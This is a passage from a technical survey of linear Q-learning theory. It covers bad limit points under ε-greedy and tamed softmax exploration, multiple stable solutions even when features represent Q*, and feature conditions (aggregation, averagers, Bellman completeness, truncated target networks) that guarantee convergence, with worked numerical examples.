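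The replay buffer does not change the inclusion because it only delays the influence of each policy, and over a long stretch of learning the effects of this delay cancel except at the start and end. The target network does not change the inclusion either, because its weights catch up with those of the main network. Changing the buffer length, the target network's refresh rate or the step-size schedule therefore cannot remove a bad limit, although it may change how often a run ends there.

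Boundedness is the condition that Q-learning may violate. It can fail even when the features represent Q*. Take the one-state example with features 1 and 3, but set γ = 0.99 and the rewards to −1.97 and 0.03. The optimal values are then exactly 1 and 3, so θ = 1 represents them. If the agent chooses randomly 10% of the time, the average update is

0.013(θ − 1) for θ > 0,

−1.87 − 0.311θ for θ < 0.

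The weight θ moves away from its optimal value of 1. It grows without limit if it starts above 1, and goes to −6.0 if it starts below. At −6.0, the greedy policy always takes the first action and has a return of −197, compared with 3 for the optimal policy.

Reducing exploration to 5% random choices helps here. The update for positive θ becomes 0.0385(1 − θ), so the mean dynamics reach the optimal solution from any positive start. The bad solution still exists, at about −12, and attracts every negative start. Lim and Lee found a similar effect in another example, where raising ε creates a solution that encodes the optimal policy, but Q-learning cannot converge to it.

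### Four candidate limits

In the two-state problem, A is positive definite in all four cones, so the average update points back towards the origin whenever the weights are large. The inclusion has four resting points:

| Weights | Greedy policy (s₁, s₂) | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | a₂, a₁: optimal | stable |
| (0.23, −0.59) | a₂, a₂ | stable |
| (−1.07, 0.20) | switches between a₁, a₁ and a₁, a₂ | stable |
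| (−0.52, −0.45) | on the border between a₁, a₂ and a₂, a₂ | unstable |

Gopalan and Thoppe state that these single points are the only sets that meet the theorem's description, but do not give a formal proof.

The suboptimal solution at (0.23, −0.59) persists because the agent seldom takes the action that would correct it. The estimate for a₁ in s₂ is −0.56 there, while its average target is 0.50. This error would push the estimate up, but this state-action pair makes up only 1.7% of the data, so the smaller errors of more common pairs cancel its effect on the shared weights. The weights for Q* have no errors, but the update does not compare the two solutions.

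The point (−1.07, 0.20) lies on the border between two cones, each of which has its landmark in the other. The average update there is (−0.018, 0.029) when a₂ is greedy in s₂ and (0.150, −0.248) when a₁ is greedy. Both updates move the weights towards the border, so the weights slide along it until the two updates point in opposite directions. With decreasing step sizes, the weights settle at that point, but the greedy policy keeps changing. Since the second update is about 8.5 times as large as the first, the two balance only if the weights spend about 89% of the time on the side where a₂ is greedy, which encodes the worst of the four policies.

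This limit satisfies only the condition 0 ∈ h(θ), which Gopalan and Thoppe compare to having 0 as a subgradient. The condition is weaker than the projected Bellman equation, which the limit does not solve for either policy because neither average update is zero. The two updates also balance at the unstable point, but there they point away from the border, so a small disturbance sends the weights into one cone or the other.

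The mean dynamics explain where runs can end, but not why runs from the same start ended in different places. From the optimal policy's cone, the average updates lead either to Q* or into the cone for a₂, a₂, never to the border where the third run ended. Random variation must have moved that run off the average path, which is plausible because a step size of 2/n makes the early updates very large.

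These limits are also not local optima among policies, if two policies count as neighbours when their cones share a border. The policy at (0.23, −0.59) has the optimal policy as a neighbour, and the pair of policies at the sliding point has better neighbours, including the optimal one. A search that compared the actual returns of neighbouring policies would leave both limits, but Q-learning compares estimates whose errors depend on where it currently is.

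### Convergence to the worst policy from any start

Gopalan and Thoppe's other example also has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.75 and actions chosen at random 10% of the time. Every run converges to weights of about (−2.05, −2.75), whose greedy policy takes a₂ in s₁ and a₁ in s₂. This is the worst of the four deterministic policies, with returns of −4.36 from s₁ and −1.86 from s₂. The optimal policy takes a₁ in both states, with returns of −0.34 and 0.72.

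This happens because all four landmarks, calculated from the paper's data, lie in the worst policy's cone. Even if the agent starts with the optimal policy and gathers its data with 10% exploration, the average update moves the weights towards values that encode the worst policy. A is again positive definite in every cone, so the failure is not due to divergence.

Once the agent follows the worst policy, its data no longer show the mistake clearly enough to correct it. Taking a₁ once in s₁ and then following the worst policy would return −2.66, which is better than −4.36. But the weights estimate a₁ at −4.63 and a₂ at −3.77, so the agent prefers a₂. It tries a₁ in s₁ in less than 4% of its steps, so the large error in that estimate has little influence on the weights.

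These features can express the optimal policy but, unlike those in the three-run example, cannot represent Q*. This example is therefore closer to Young and Sutton's third example, but with discounting and a process that never ends. It does not show that Q-learning can reliably converge to the worst policy from every start when Q* is representable.

Gopalan and Thoppe also tested the usual DQN with a neural network on 100 problems, each with ten states, ten actions, and random rewards and transition probabilities. They ran the algorithm for a fixed number of iterations from random initial networks. More than half of the runs ended with a worse policy than the initial one, and about 20% with a much worse one. If the final policy were unrelated to the initial one and no better on average, about half of the runs would end worse by chance, so the result suggests that DQN learned little on these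 problems. The cause is unclear, because the theorem covers only linear features and poor settings could also produce such results.

### Why a table has no such traps

With a table, ε-greedy exploration still makes the average update jump at the borders between greedy regions. But the update in every region has the form

D_**a**(T*Q − Q),

where D_**a** is a diagonal matrix that holds each pair's share of the data. Switching policies changes how fast each estimate moves, but not the value it moves towards. On a border, a weighted average of the updates just replaces D_**a** with an average of diagonal matrices.

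This makes the largest error,

V(Q) = maxₛ,ₐ |Q(s,a) − Q*(s,a)|,

a global Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity that decreases along every solution until it reaches its minimum. To see why, take the pair with the largest error. Its estimate moves towards T*Q, and because T* is a contraction in the maximum norm, T*Q is within γV of the optimal value. The error of that pair therefore shrinks at a rate of at least p(1 − γ), where p is the smallest share of the data that any pair has under any ε-greedy policy. Hence

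V(t) ≤ e^(−p(1−γ)t) V(0).

The bound holds however often the greedy policy changes, so Q* is the only possible limit. Watkins and Dayan's theorem already implied this convergence, but the new proof shows what is lost when features are used. Under function approximation, the update becomes ΦᵀD_**a**(T*Q − Q). Multiplying by Φᵀ sums the errors of state-action pairs that share weights, in proportions that depend on the current policy. A change of policy can therefore reverse the direction in which a weight moves, as it does at the sliding point. Realizability makes every error zero at Q*, but positive and negative errors can still cancel at other weights.

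### Sutton's question about chattering

Gopalan and Thoppe write that their theorem "resolves the open question" that Sutton posed in 1999. Under their sampling assumption, the theorem characterises the chattering. The bounded weights approach an invariant set of a known differential inclusion, and chattering between policies can correspond to a resting point on a border. However, the theorem does not bound the quality of these policies. Sutton had observed chattering near a good policy, but the linear DQN run in the two-state problem chattered between the two worst policies.

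The characterisation is also less specific than a list of limits. In the 2022 version, Gopalan and Thoppe applied it to Gordon's problem, in which SARSA chooses between an upper and a lower path. When 10% of choices are random, every point where all three weights have the same value between −1.95 and −1.05 is an equilibrium of the inclusion. They conjectured that only these single points are chain transitive. If so, the weights would converge to one of them under decreasing step sizes, although the policy might keep switching.

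But the whole segment of resting points is also chain transitive, because small jumps can connect any two of its points. The theorem therefore does not rule out weights that drift back and forth along the segment forever, more and more slowly. This is compatible with Gordon's report that decaying step sizes slow the chattering without ending it.

Finding the limits in advance requires the transition probabilities and rewards, which a learning agent does not have. It also requires examining every greedy region, and the number of regions can grow quickly with the number of states and features. Gopalan and Thoppe instead suggest designing algorithms so that the inclusion's stable limits lie in regions with good policies, but they do not construct such an algorithm. Their theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and *Convergence Rates of Linear Q-Learning* (2025) contrasts this with results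 for softmax exploration.

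## Softmax exploration: bounded weights and two stable solutions

Gopalan and Thoppe's theorem describes the limits of linear Q-learning only if the weights stay bounded, and it must account for an ε-greedy policy that changes abruptly at the borders between greedy regions. A softmax policy whose temperature grows with the weights changes continuously instead. If it includes little random exploration, the weights also stay bounded and the projected Bellman equation has a solution. The equation can have several solutions, though, and a wrong one can attract the weights even when the features represent Q* exactly.

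### A temperature that grows with the weights

An ordinary softmax policy has a fixed temperature τ, so it becomes greedier as the weights grow. When the weights are very large, it switches between actions almost as abruptly as a greedy policy.

Meyn, in *The Projected Bellman Equation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), avoids this with a "tamed" softmax policy. Once the weight vector is longer than 1, the temperature is ‖θ‖/κ, where κ is a fixed constant, so the probabilities are proportional to

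exp(κQ(s,a)/‖θ‖).

The policy's action probabilities depend on the direction of the weight vector θ but not on its length. Suppose there is one weight, two actions with features 1 and 3, and κ = 2. The policy chooses the second action 98.2% of the time, whether θ is 1 or 1,000. An ordinary softmax policy with temperature τ = 0.5 gives the same probability at θ = 1, but at θ = 1,000 it practically never takes the first action. To keep exploring, the agent also takes a random action with probability ε.

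Taming raises the temperature as the weights grow, which makes the policy less sensitive to changes in θ. The average update multiplies the frequencies of the data by the weights, so a small change in those frequencies affects the update more when the weights are large. The reduced sensitivity compensates for this and keeps the average update Lipschitz continuous, as standard stochastic approximation theorems require.

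### Nearly greedy data keep the weights bounded

For very large weights the rewards hardly matter, and the average update shortens θ if θᵀAθ is positive. In Q-learning,

θᵀAθ = E[Q(s,a)²] − γE[Q(s,a) maxᵦ Q(s′,b)].

If the agent always acted greedily, the maximum would equal Q(s′,a′), the value of the action it takes next. The convergence proof for policy evaluation would then apply and give θᵀAθ ≥ (1 − γ)E[Q(s,a)²].

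Random actions weaken this inequality, because the agent then does not take the action whose value appears in the target. Meyn shows that they lower the right-hand side by at most γ√(ε/(1 − ε)) · E[Q(s,a)²]. The result is still positive if

ε < (1 − γ)² / [(1 − γ)² + γ²].

This limit is 10% for γ = 0.75, 1.2% for γ = 0.9 and 0.01% for γ = 0.99. The softmax choice also falls short of the maximum by an average of at most ‖θ‖/κ times the logarithm of the number of actions. A large enough κ makes this shortfall harmless.

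Meyn's theorem therefore requires ε to be below the limit and κ above a threshold that depends on ε and γ. It also assumes a finite process, non-redundant features, and a unique long-run distribution under purely random actions. With the usual step sizes, the weights then eventually stay, with probability 1, within a fixed distance of the origin that does not depend on their starting values.

The theorem also guarantees that the projected Bellman equation has at least one solution. Because the average update points inwards far from the origin, a small step along it maps some bounded convex set into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this continuous map has at least one fixed point, where the average update is zero. With a fixed behaviour policy, the equation may have no solution, as in the one-state example with features 1 and 3, rewards of 4 and 0, and γ = 0.9.

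Meyn proves both conclusions for a variant of SARSA that uses the same policy, with any ε between 0 and 1 and any positive κ. The variant's target uses an action drawn from the behaviour policy, so exploration creates no mismatch between the data and the target.

Meyn's partial result for the ε-greedy policy itself is that a solution exists if ε is below the same limit and the agent can choose randomly between tied greedy actions. Any solution strictly inside a greedy region is also locally stable, meaning that the mean dynamics return to it after a small disturbance, whether the solution is good or bad.

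### The belief that linear Q-learning diverges

*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) reports that, until Meyn's result, researchers widely believed linear Q-learning could diverge. The counterexamples behind that belief are correct, but they depend on how the agent collects its data. In Baird's star example, the weights diverge when the algorithm updates all states equally often, but an agent that followed its own estimates would not update them equally often.

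The one-state example with features 1 and 3 shows how the data matter. With γ = 0.9 and ε-greedy exploration, the coefficient A for positive θ is

A = 0.9 − 1.3ε.

It is −0.4 if all actions are random, which is why Q-learning diverged on data from two equally likely actions. It is positive whenever ε is below 0.69. Meyn's general condition would require ε below 0.012, which is far stricter than necessary for this example.

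Experiments on Baird's star are consistent with this. Meyn modified the problem by giving the seventh state a cost of −10, and trained Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration. With 50% random actions, the estimates converged for γ = 0.95 and diverged for γ = 0.99. With 5%, 10% or 20% random actions, they were also stable at γ = 0.99. With very little exploration, learning becomes slow because some eigenvalues of the linearised update approach zero. Liu and colleagues ran unmodified linear Q-learning on the star with the tamed policy, γ = 0.99, κ = 100 and 10% random actions. The weights stayed bounded in ten runs of about 1,500 steps.

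Linear Q-learning can still diverge if the agent explores too much for its discount factor, as in the one-state example where θ = 1 represents Q*. Its stability therefore depends on how closely the behaviour policy matches the greedy one.

Meyn's proof puts an upper limit on random exploration and a lower limit on κ, so it needs a policy that is close to greedy. Taming is there to keep the policy smooth. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, write instead that taming preserves exploration, whereas standard policies become too greedy as the weights grow, which pushes the weights to infinity. Meyn's proof does not support this explanation.

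Bounded weights can still encode a bad policy. In the one-state example with rewards of 4 and 0, γ = 0.9 and 10% random actions, the mean dynamics of ε-greedy Q-learning reach θ = 0.26 from any start, where the greedy policy always takes the worse action. A tamed policy with a large κ gives nearly the same limit.

### How fast the weights reach the bounded set

Liu and colleagues added a rate to Meyn's theorem in 2025. For step sizes α/(t + t₀), with a large enough t₀, they prove that after some initial period

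E‖θₜ‖² ≤ C₁‖θ₀‖² / (t + t₀)^(C₂α) + C₃,

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. The first term measures the influence of the initial weights and goes to zero. The second does not shrink, so the bound leaves the weights free to move around indefinitely in a region of fixed size. The analysis uses a single stream of experience and needs no target network, replay buffer, regularisation or projection onto a ball. With a table and an ordinary softmax policy mixed with random actions, the same technique gives a rate of convergence to Q* itself.

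A bound on the average squared length does not ensure that an individual run stays bounded. The 2026 paper, which Liu and colleagues first posted in September 2025, illustrates this with a random process that shrinks slightly at each step n but jumps by (n + 1)^¼ with probability 1/(n + 1). Its average never exceeds 1, but the jumps never stop and keep growing, so the process is unbounded with probability 1. Linear Q-learning cannot jump like this, because one update changes the weights by at most a constant times the step size times 1 + ‖θ‖.

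Using this restriction, Liu and colleagues prove rates that hold for individual runs with probability 1, as well as high-probability and higher-moment bounds. If the step sizes fall as t^(−ν), with ν between ⅔ and 1, the distance from the weights to a fixed ball shrinks faster than t^(−ζ) for any positive ζ below ¾ν − ½, so the exponent approaches one quarter at best. These rates don't describe how the weights behave inside the ball.

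Liu and colleagues' theorems do not establish their claim that convergence to a single point is "generally unattainable" without strong assumptions or changes to the algorithm. Each run might still converge, with different runs reaching different points, as in an example that Mehta and Meyn published in February 2026.

### Building a second solution

Mehta and Meyn ask whether the solution is unique in what should be an ideal case, with two features, one of which is Q*. The weights (1, 0) represent Q* and are always a solution. Gopalan and Thoppe's two-state problem also had a feature equal to Q* and a stable wrong solution, but its ε-greedy policy changed abruptly wherever the greedy action changed. Mehta and Meyn show that a stable wrong solution can exist even with a smooth policy covered by the boundedness theorem.

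Their second feature, Q₂, is the optimal Q-function of the same process with a different cost function. (They state the problem in costs, so the greedy action is the one with the lowest estimate.) The worked example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75:

| State | Action | Chance that the next state is 0 | True cost | Second cost | Q* | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.216 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.94 | 6.56 |
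| 0 | 1 | 0.608 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 2.92 | 8.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.844 | 2.34 | 0.83 | 4.41 | 5.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.92 | 3.68 |

The optimal policy for the true cost takes action 1 in both states. The greedy policy for Q₂ takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. The two cost functions agree only on the two state-action pairs that this greedy policy visits.

Suppose the weights are (0, 1), so that the estimates equal Q₂, and the agent acts greedily. It then sees only the first and last rows of the table. For the first row, the target is

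3.33 + 0.75 · (0.216 · 6.56 + 0.784 · 3.68) = 6.56,

which equals the estimate. The last row has no error either. Since the costs agree on these rows, the estimates are also the true costs of following the policy: 6.56 from state 0 and 3.68 from state 1. The optimal policy would cost 2.92 and 1.92. (A text version of the paper gives Q₂ as 3.5603 in the first row, but the Bellman equation and the other three entries require 6.5603.)

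The estimates are wrong in the rows that the agent does not see. The true cost of taking action 1 once in state 0 and then returning to the second policy is 5.10, less than the 6.56 from continuing with action 0. But the estimate computed from the weights is 8.57, so the agent avoids the action that would reveal the error. Similarly, in Young and Sutton's third example, the agent never visited the states whose values were wrong. In that example, however, the features could not represent the true values of all states.

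The contraction property of T* guarantees a unique fixed point only if the Bellman equation must hold at all four state-action pairs. When the data is nearly greedy, errors at two of these pairs have almost no effect on the projected Bellman equation, and two weights are enough to fit the other two pairs exactly.

### Why both solutions are stable

Near (0, 1) the greedy policy stays the same, and nearly all the data come from it. Q-learning then behaves almost exactly like on-policy temporal-difference evaluation of that policy, and the average update of such an evaluation is stable. The same argument applies near (1, 0), where the greedy policy is the optimal one.

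Mehta and Meyn prove this for small ε and large κ, assuming that the two features are independent on the data of each policy and that neither policy involves a tie. Random exploration and the softmax choice move the wrong solution by at most a constant times ε + 1/κ, but do not remove it. With κ = 20 and ε = 0.001, it moves from (0, 1) to (0.0076, 0.9942). The correct solution does not move, because Q* has no error on any pair. The conclusion also holds for ε-greedy exploration.

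In this example, the wrong solution also persists under much more exploration. For an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1, the costs and transition probabilities put it at (0.50, 0.63), where the greedy policy is still the wrong one. The solution disappears only when ε exceeds about 0.12. Meyn's condition for boundedness at γ = 0.75 is ε < 0.1, so the wrong solution exists at every exploration rate that satisfies the condition.

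The construction can start from any policy. It keeps the true cost on the pairs that policy visits and raises the cost of the other actions until the policy is optimal under the new cost. If the features are independent on the relevant data, the theorem then gives a stable solution that encodes the chosen policy. In this process, the chosen policy could even be the worst one, which always takes action 0 and has a cost of 11.7 from state 0.

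Features that contain Q* are therefore not enough, because an additional feature can create another stable solution. Mehta and Meyn found the same pattern when they minimised the Bellman residual with this behaviour policy.

### Five hundred runs from one starting point

Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times for 5,000 steps each, with κ = 20 and ε = 0.001. Every run started at (0.5, 0.6), which they chose so that the runs would split about equally between the two solutions. They then estimated the cost of each final policy by simulation.

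They report exactly two solutions for these settings, but the costs and transition probabilities imply a third, at about (0.51, 0.59). A third solution must exist because a continuous update in the plane that points inwards at large distances cannot have two stable solutions and no others. The third solution is unstable, so the average update carries nearby weights away from it and towards one of the stable solutions. The 500 runs started very close to it, so small random differences early in a run could determine where it ended.

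Because the algorithm may not converge to the right solution, Mehta and Meyn recommend running it several times, estimating the performance of each resulting policy and keeping the best. If each run has a 50% chance of success, ten independent runs all fail with a probability of about one in a thousand. But that chance depends on the initial weights, and runs that start close to the wrong solution will rarely move far from it, so it makes sense to vary the initial weights between runs.

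Choosing among the solutions has to rely on the measured performance of their policies. The projected Bellman error is zero at every solution, and the unprojected error hardly helps if the agent measures it on its own data. At the weights (0, 1), the mean squared Bellman residual is only about 0.0025 on data with 0.1% random actions, compared with about 3.6 on data with fully random actions.

A faster algorithm could still converge to the wrong solution. Zap Q-learning multiplies each update by an estimate of A⁻¹, which speeds up learning and can stabilise it. Meyn proves that, with ε-greedy exploration below the limit, a solution inside a greedy region attracts Zap's mean dynamics from everywhere in that region. In the two-state example, these dynamics would therefore converge to the wrong solution from any starting point where the wrong policy is greedy.

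### Fully random training

In this example, the agent does best if it ignores its estimates during training. Mehta and Meyn find that when all actions are random, (1, 0) is the only solution and the mean dynamics reach it from every starting point. They write that no theory explains this success.

If both actions are equally likely in each state, the agent encounters the large error in the estimate for action 1 in state 0 about a quarter of the time. The average update that applies in the wrong policy's greedy region would then be zero only at (1.20, 0.21). Those weights lie in the optimal policy's region, so the wrong policy's region no longer contains a solution.

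Mehta and Meyn's one-dimensional examples show that training with fully random actions can fail even when the features represent Q*. In the one-state example with γ = 0.99 and Q* at θ = 1, the average update under random actions is 0.94(θ − 1), which drives the weight away from the correct value.

Training on random data can make the update unstable, because the data may differ too much from what the greedy policy would generate. Nearly greedy data keep the update stable but contain too few of the actions that would correct a wrong estimate. No known choice of ε avoids both problems in every process.

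### Convergence beyond one weight

Mehta and Meyn prove convergence under the tamed policy only for a single weight. In that case, if ε is small enough and κ is large enough, there are finitely many solutions and each run converges to one of them with probability 1, though different runs may reach different solutions. With one weight, the mean dynamics move along a line, where a bounded trajectory cannot return to a point it has left and so must converge.

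With two weights, the mean dynamics could instead cycle forever, and with three or more they could behave in more complicated ways. Mehta and Meyn do not give an example of such cycling, and the runs they describe in the two-state example each approach one of the two stable solutions. But existing theorems do not rule out endless cycling, even though the policy is smooth and the weights are bounded.

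Two later papers, *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* and *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (both 2026), derive uniqueness from different assumptions, namely conditions on the joint spectral radius. Both analyses assume a fixed data distribution, whereas Mehta and Meyn's second solution arises because each policy generates data that support its own estimates.

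## Features for which Q-learning reaches the optimal policy

In Mehta and Meyn's two-state example, Q-learning can fail to find Q* even though the features can represent it. Stronger conditions on the features guarantee a single solution that equals Q* or lies within a known distance of it. Most of these conditions do this by preserving the contraction of T* in the maximum norm. Error in this norm also matters for the policy, because one bad estimate can make a greedy agent choose the wrong action.

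### From accurate values to a good policy

Let ε be the largest error |Q(s,a) − Q*(s,a)| over all state-action pairs, and let g be the smallest gap in any state between the optimal values of the best and second-best actions. If ε is below g/2, the greedy policy is optimal. To see why, compare the best action a in some state with any other action b:

Q(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) − ε ≥ Q*(s,b) + g − ε ≥ Q(s,b) + g − 2ε > Q(s,b).

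With a larger ε, the greedy policy may choose b instead of a. This requires Q(s,b) ≥ Q(s,a), so the true value of b is at most 2ε below that of a. An agent that makes such a mistake at every step loses at most

2ε + γ·2ε + γ²·2ε + … = 2ε/(1 − γ).

The process with states A and B, where γ is 0.9 and errors below 0.4 leave the greedy policy optimal, shows that neither bound can be improved. With an error of exactly 0.4, the estimates for staying in A and for moving can both be 17.6. If the agent always breaks this tie by staying, it never leaves A and gets a return of 10 instead of 18. The loss of 8 exactly equals the bound, 2 · 0.4/0.1.

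### One weight per cell

State aggregation divides the state-action pairs into cells and gives each cell a single weight. A pair's features are 1 for its own cell and 0 for all others. Projecting a function onto these features replaces its values in each cell with their average, weighted by the data. The absolute value of an average never exceeds the largest absolute value being averaged, so this projection does not expand the maximum norm. Kara (2026) uses this in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* to show that ΠT* is a contraction with factor γ. The projected Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution for any γ below 1 and any fixed behaviour policy that reaches every cell.

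Q-learning finds this solution because the cells do not overlap. This makes the matrix Σ diagonal, with entries equal to each cell's share of the data. The average update therefore moves every weight straight towards its value in ΠT*Q, and the weights differ only in how fast they move.

Random noise does not change the limit. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, analyse any method whose average step points from the current estimate to its image under a contraction. The maximum norm is not smooth, which makes the effect of noise hard to bound, so they replace it with a smooth norm close enough that the map still shrinks errors. With suitable step sizes, the expected squared error after k steps is of order 1/k. The analysis does not cover linear Q-learning in general, because ΠT* may not be a contraction and Σ can change the direction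 of the step.

An agent that sees only cells cannot distinguish the states within them, so its observations do not form a Markov decision process. Kara proves that Q-learning still converges with probability 1 if the behaviour policy is fixed and long-run averages exist. It converges to the optimal values of an artificial process, whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over each cell and depend on the behaviour policy.

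The contraction also bounds the distance from the solution Q̄ to Q*. Since Q̄ = ΠT*Q̄ and Q* = T*Q*,

‖Q̄ − Q*‖ ≤ ‖ΠT*Q̄ − ΠT*Q*‖ + ‖ΠQ* − Q*‖ ≤ γ‖Q̄ − Q*‖ + ‖ΠQ* − Q*‖.

The error is therefore at most ‖ΠQ* − Q*‖/(1 − γ). If Q* varies by at most δ within any cell, the error is at most δ/(1 − γ), and the greedy policy's value is at most 2δ/(1 − γ)² below optimal.

This bound is of little use when the cells are coarse. The two-weight version of the A and B process, with one weight for staying and one for moving, is an example of aggregation. The optimal value of staying varies by 2.8 between the two states, so the bound on the loss is 560, although no return exceeds 20. With some data, the only solution encodes the worse of the two representable policies. The gap argument would guarantee the optimal policy only if δ were below 0.04.

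Finer cells reduce δ. Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021), in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*, prove that Q-learning on a grid converges for continuous states and actions if the transition probabilities vary continuously in a weak sense. Depending on the assumptions, they either bound the loss explicitly or show that it vanishes as the grid becomes finer. In a continuous state space, such an argument can often prove only near-optimality, because if different actions are best in different regions, their optimal values are usually equal at the border, where the gap between them is therefore zero.

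The number of cells in a fine grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of six state variables into 100 intervals gives 10¹² cells for every action.

### Averages that overlap

Other features besides cells also preserve the contraction. In 1995, Geoffrey Gordon showed that value iteration converges with any "averager", a fitting method that makes each fitted value a fixed weighted average of target values, with non-negative weights that sum to at most 1. Nearest-neighbour methods and many forms of interpolation are averagers. At about the same time, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved that Q-learning converges with soft aggregation, in which a state belongs to several cells with fixed probabilities. Szepesvári and Smart extended the idea to interpolation in 2004.

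*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, August 2026) allows infinitely many weights. The method alternates between reconstructing Q(s,a) from the weights, using non-negative features that sum to at most 1, and compressing the Bellman targets back into weights, each of which is an average of the targets over the data. Neither step expands the maximum norm, so the full cycle is a contraction with factor γ and has a single fixed point. The distance from the reconstructed values to Q* is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error from compressing and reconstructing Q*.

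For a finite number of weights, the simpler of Wang's two learning rules is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α κᵢ(s,a) [ r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b) − θᵢ ],

where κᵢ(s,a), between 0 and 1, sets how much the pair (s,a) counts towards weight i. Linear Q-learning would subtract the estimate Q(s,a) inside the bracket. Subtracting θᵢ instead makes each weight move towards its own average of the targets, as it would with cells.

Wang proves that after n steps from a single run of a fixed behaviour policy, the largest error in the weights is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. With J weights, the bound depends on J only through √(log J). With infinitely many, it depends on how many clearly different weights there are. One application is a neural network whose earlier layers stay frozen while the output weights learn. Even a very wide network of this kind can be easy to train if many of its units respond in nearly the same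 way. The constant in the bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1.

The different update matters. Ordinary Q-learning diverges in the one-state example with features scaled to 1/3 and 1, rewards of 4 and 0 and γ = 0.9. Wang's rule, with κ equal to the features and equally likely actions, has the average update

0.667 − 0.067θ

for positive θ and converges to 10 from any start. The estimates are then 3.3 and 10, so the greedy policy always takes the second action and has a return of 0, compared with 40 for the first. Any other averaging that gives the first action some weight also leads to a positive θ and the same bad policy. The averaging step has fixed the divergence, but the features still represent Q* = (40, 36) very badly.

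### Bellman completeness

Bellman completeness requires T* to map every representable function to a representable function. Projection leaves representable functions unchanged, so ΠT*Q = T*Q for every representable Q. The projected Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution, Q*. This holds for any data in which no feature is redundant, even if the behaviour policy changes with the weights.

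Linear Markov decision processes are the best-known case. In these, the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in the features:

r(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s′),

where w is a fixed vector and μ(s′) is a fixed vector for each next state. For any function Q, representable or not,

T*Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·[ w + γ Σₛ′ μ(s′) maxᵦ Q(s′,b) ],

which is a weighted sum of the features.

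Completeness is much stronger than realizability. Even when the features can represent Q*, ΠT* need not coincide with T*. In the one-state example with γ = 0.99 and Q* at θ = 1, ΠT* multiplies small distances from the correct weight by 1.188. Kara's summary of earlier work states that representing Q* is sufficient, but the main text correctly requires a linear process.

Adding features can also destroy completeness, but never realizability. If every reward is 1, a single constant feature is complete, because T* maps the constant c to the constant 1 + γc. If we add a feature that is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, T* maps it to a function that the two features may be unable to represent, because that function depends on the probability of reaching that state.

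Completeness is enough for fitted value iteration (also called projected value iteration) to reach the optimal policy when the fits are exact, because the largest error shrinks by a factor of γ in every round. In the A and B process, starting from estimates of zero, the error is below 0.4 after 38 rounds, and the greedy policy is optimal from then on. With sampled data, each round also adds some regression error.

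Completeness does not guarantee that the incremental update of Q-learning converges. In the earlier two-state example, the estimates are θ and 2θ, both states lead to the second one, and all rewards are zero. Giving the second state an extra feature of its own changes the estimates to θ₁ and 2θ₁ + θ₂. These features can represent any pair of values, so they are complete. With γ = 0.9 and half of the updates from each state, the matrix A has the rows (−0.2, −0.35) and (0.1, 0.05). Its eigenvalues are −0.075 ± 0.139i. Their real part is negative, so the weights spiral outwards however small the step size. Value iteration converges to zero on the same example, because each step replaces both values, v₁ and v₂, with 0.9v₂.

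With complete features, the first two of the five claims can fail for Q-learning, but the last three hold: any limit solves the projected Bellman equation, the solution is unique, and its greedy policy is optimal.

### Target networks and truncation

A target network makes Q-learning behave more like fitted value iteration. The main weights solve an ordinary regression problem while the target network is frozen, and each refresh of the target network starts a new regression problem. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, tested a target network on a version of Baird's star with 14 independent features for the 14 state-action pairs. Ordinary Q-learning diverged despite the complete features, and adding a target network stopped the divergence.

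A target network cannot help if value iteration itself diverges. Chen and colleagues give an example with two states, two actions and a single weight θ, in which one round of value iteration replaces a positive θ with 1 + 1.2γθ. For γ above 5/6, θ grows without limit, with or without a target network.

Their remedy is to truncate the target network's estimates. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no optimal value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the algorithm cuts off every next-state estimate at plus or minus that number. If Q̂ₜ denotes the truncated estimates after round t, then

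‖Q̂ₜ₊₁ − Q*‖ ≤ γ‖Q̂ₜ − Q*‖ + (fitting error in round t).

Without truncation, the fitting error can grow along with the estimates. With truncation, the functions to fit are bounded, so the error is too.

The theorem bounds the expected largest error after T rounds by a sum of four terms. The first is γᵀ times the initial error. The second and third come from the inner regression, one because it stops after finitely many steps and the other because its samples are noisy. These three terms can be made arbitrarily small, using on the order of 1/ε² samples for accuracy ε, up to logarithmic factors. The fourth term does not shrink with more data. It equals E/(1 − γ), where E is the largest possible error from fitting and truncating a Bellman target.

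The theorem requires only enough exploration, with no limit on γ and no need for the behaviour policy to resemble the greedy one. E is zero for a table, for any features that can represent every function, and in a linear process, so the estimates approach Q* in these cases. Chen and colleagues also list Bellman completeness, but their proof does not quite cover it, because they define E over representable functions, while the algorithm fits targets computed from truncated functions, which may not be representable.

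In their own two-state example, the truncated algorithm converged to a positive weight, which gives the optimal policy. But in the one-state example with features 1 and 3, γ = 0.9 and rewards of 4 and 0, the algorithm truncated at 40 converges to θ = 14.8, where the greedy policy always takes the second, worse action. The targets there equal the optimal values, 40 and 36, but the least-squares fit to them is again θ = 14.8, which gives estimates of 14.8 and 44.4. E is at least 25.2, so the theorem's error bound is at least 252, although no truncated estimate can be wrong by more than 80.

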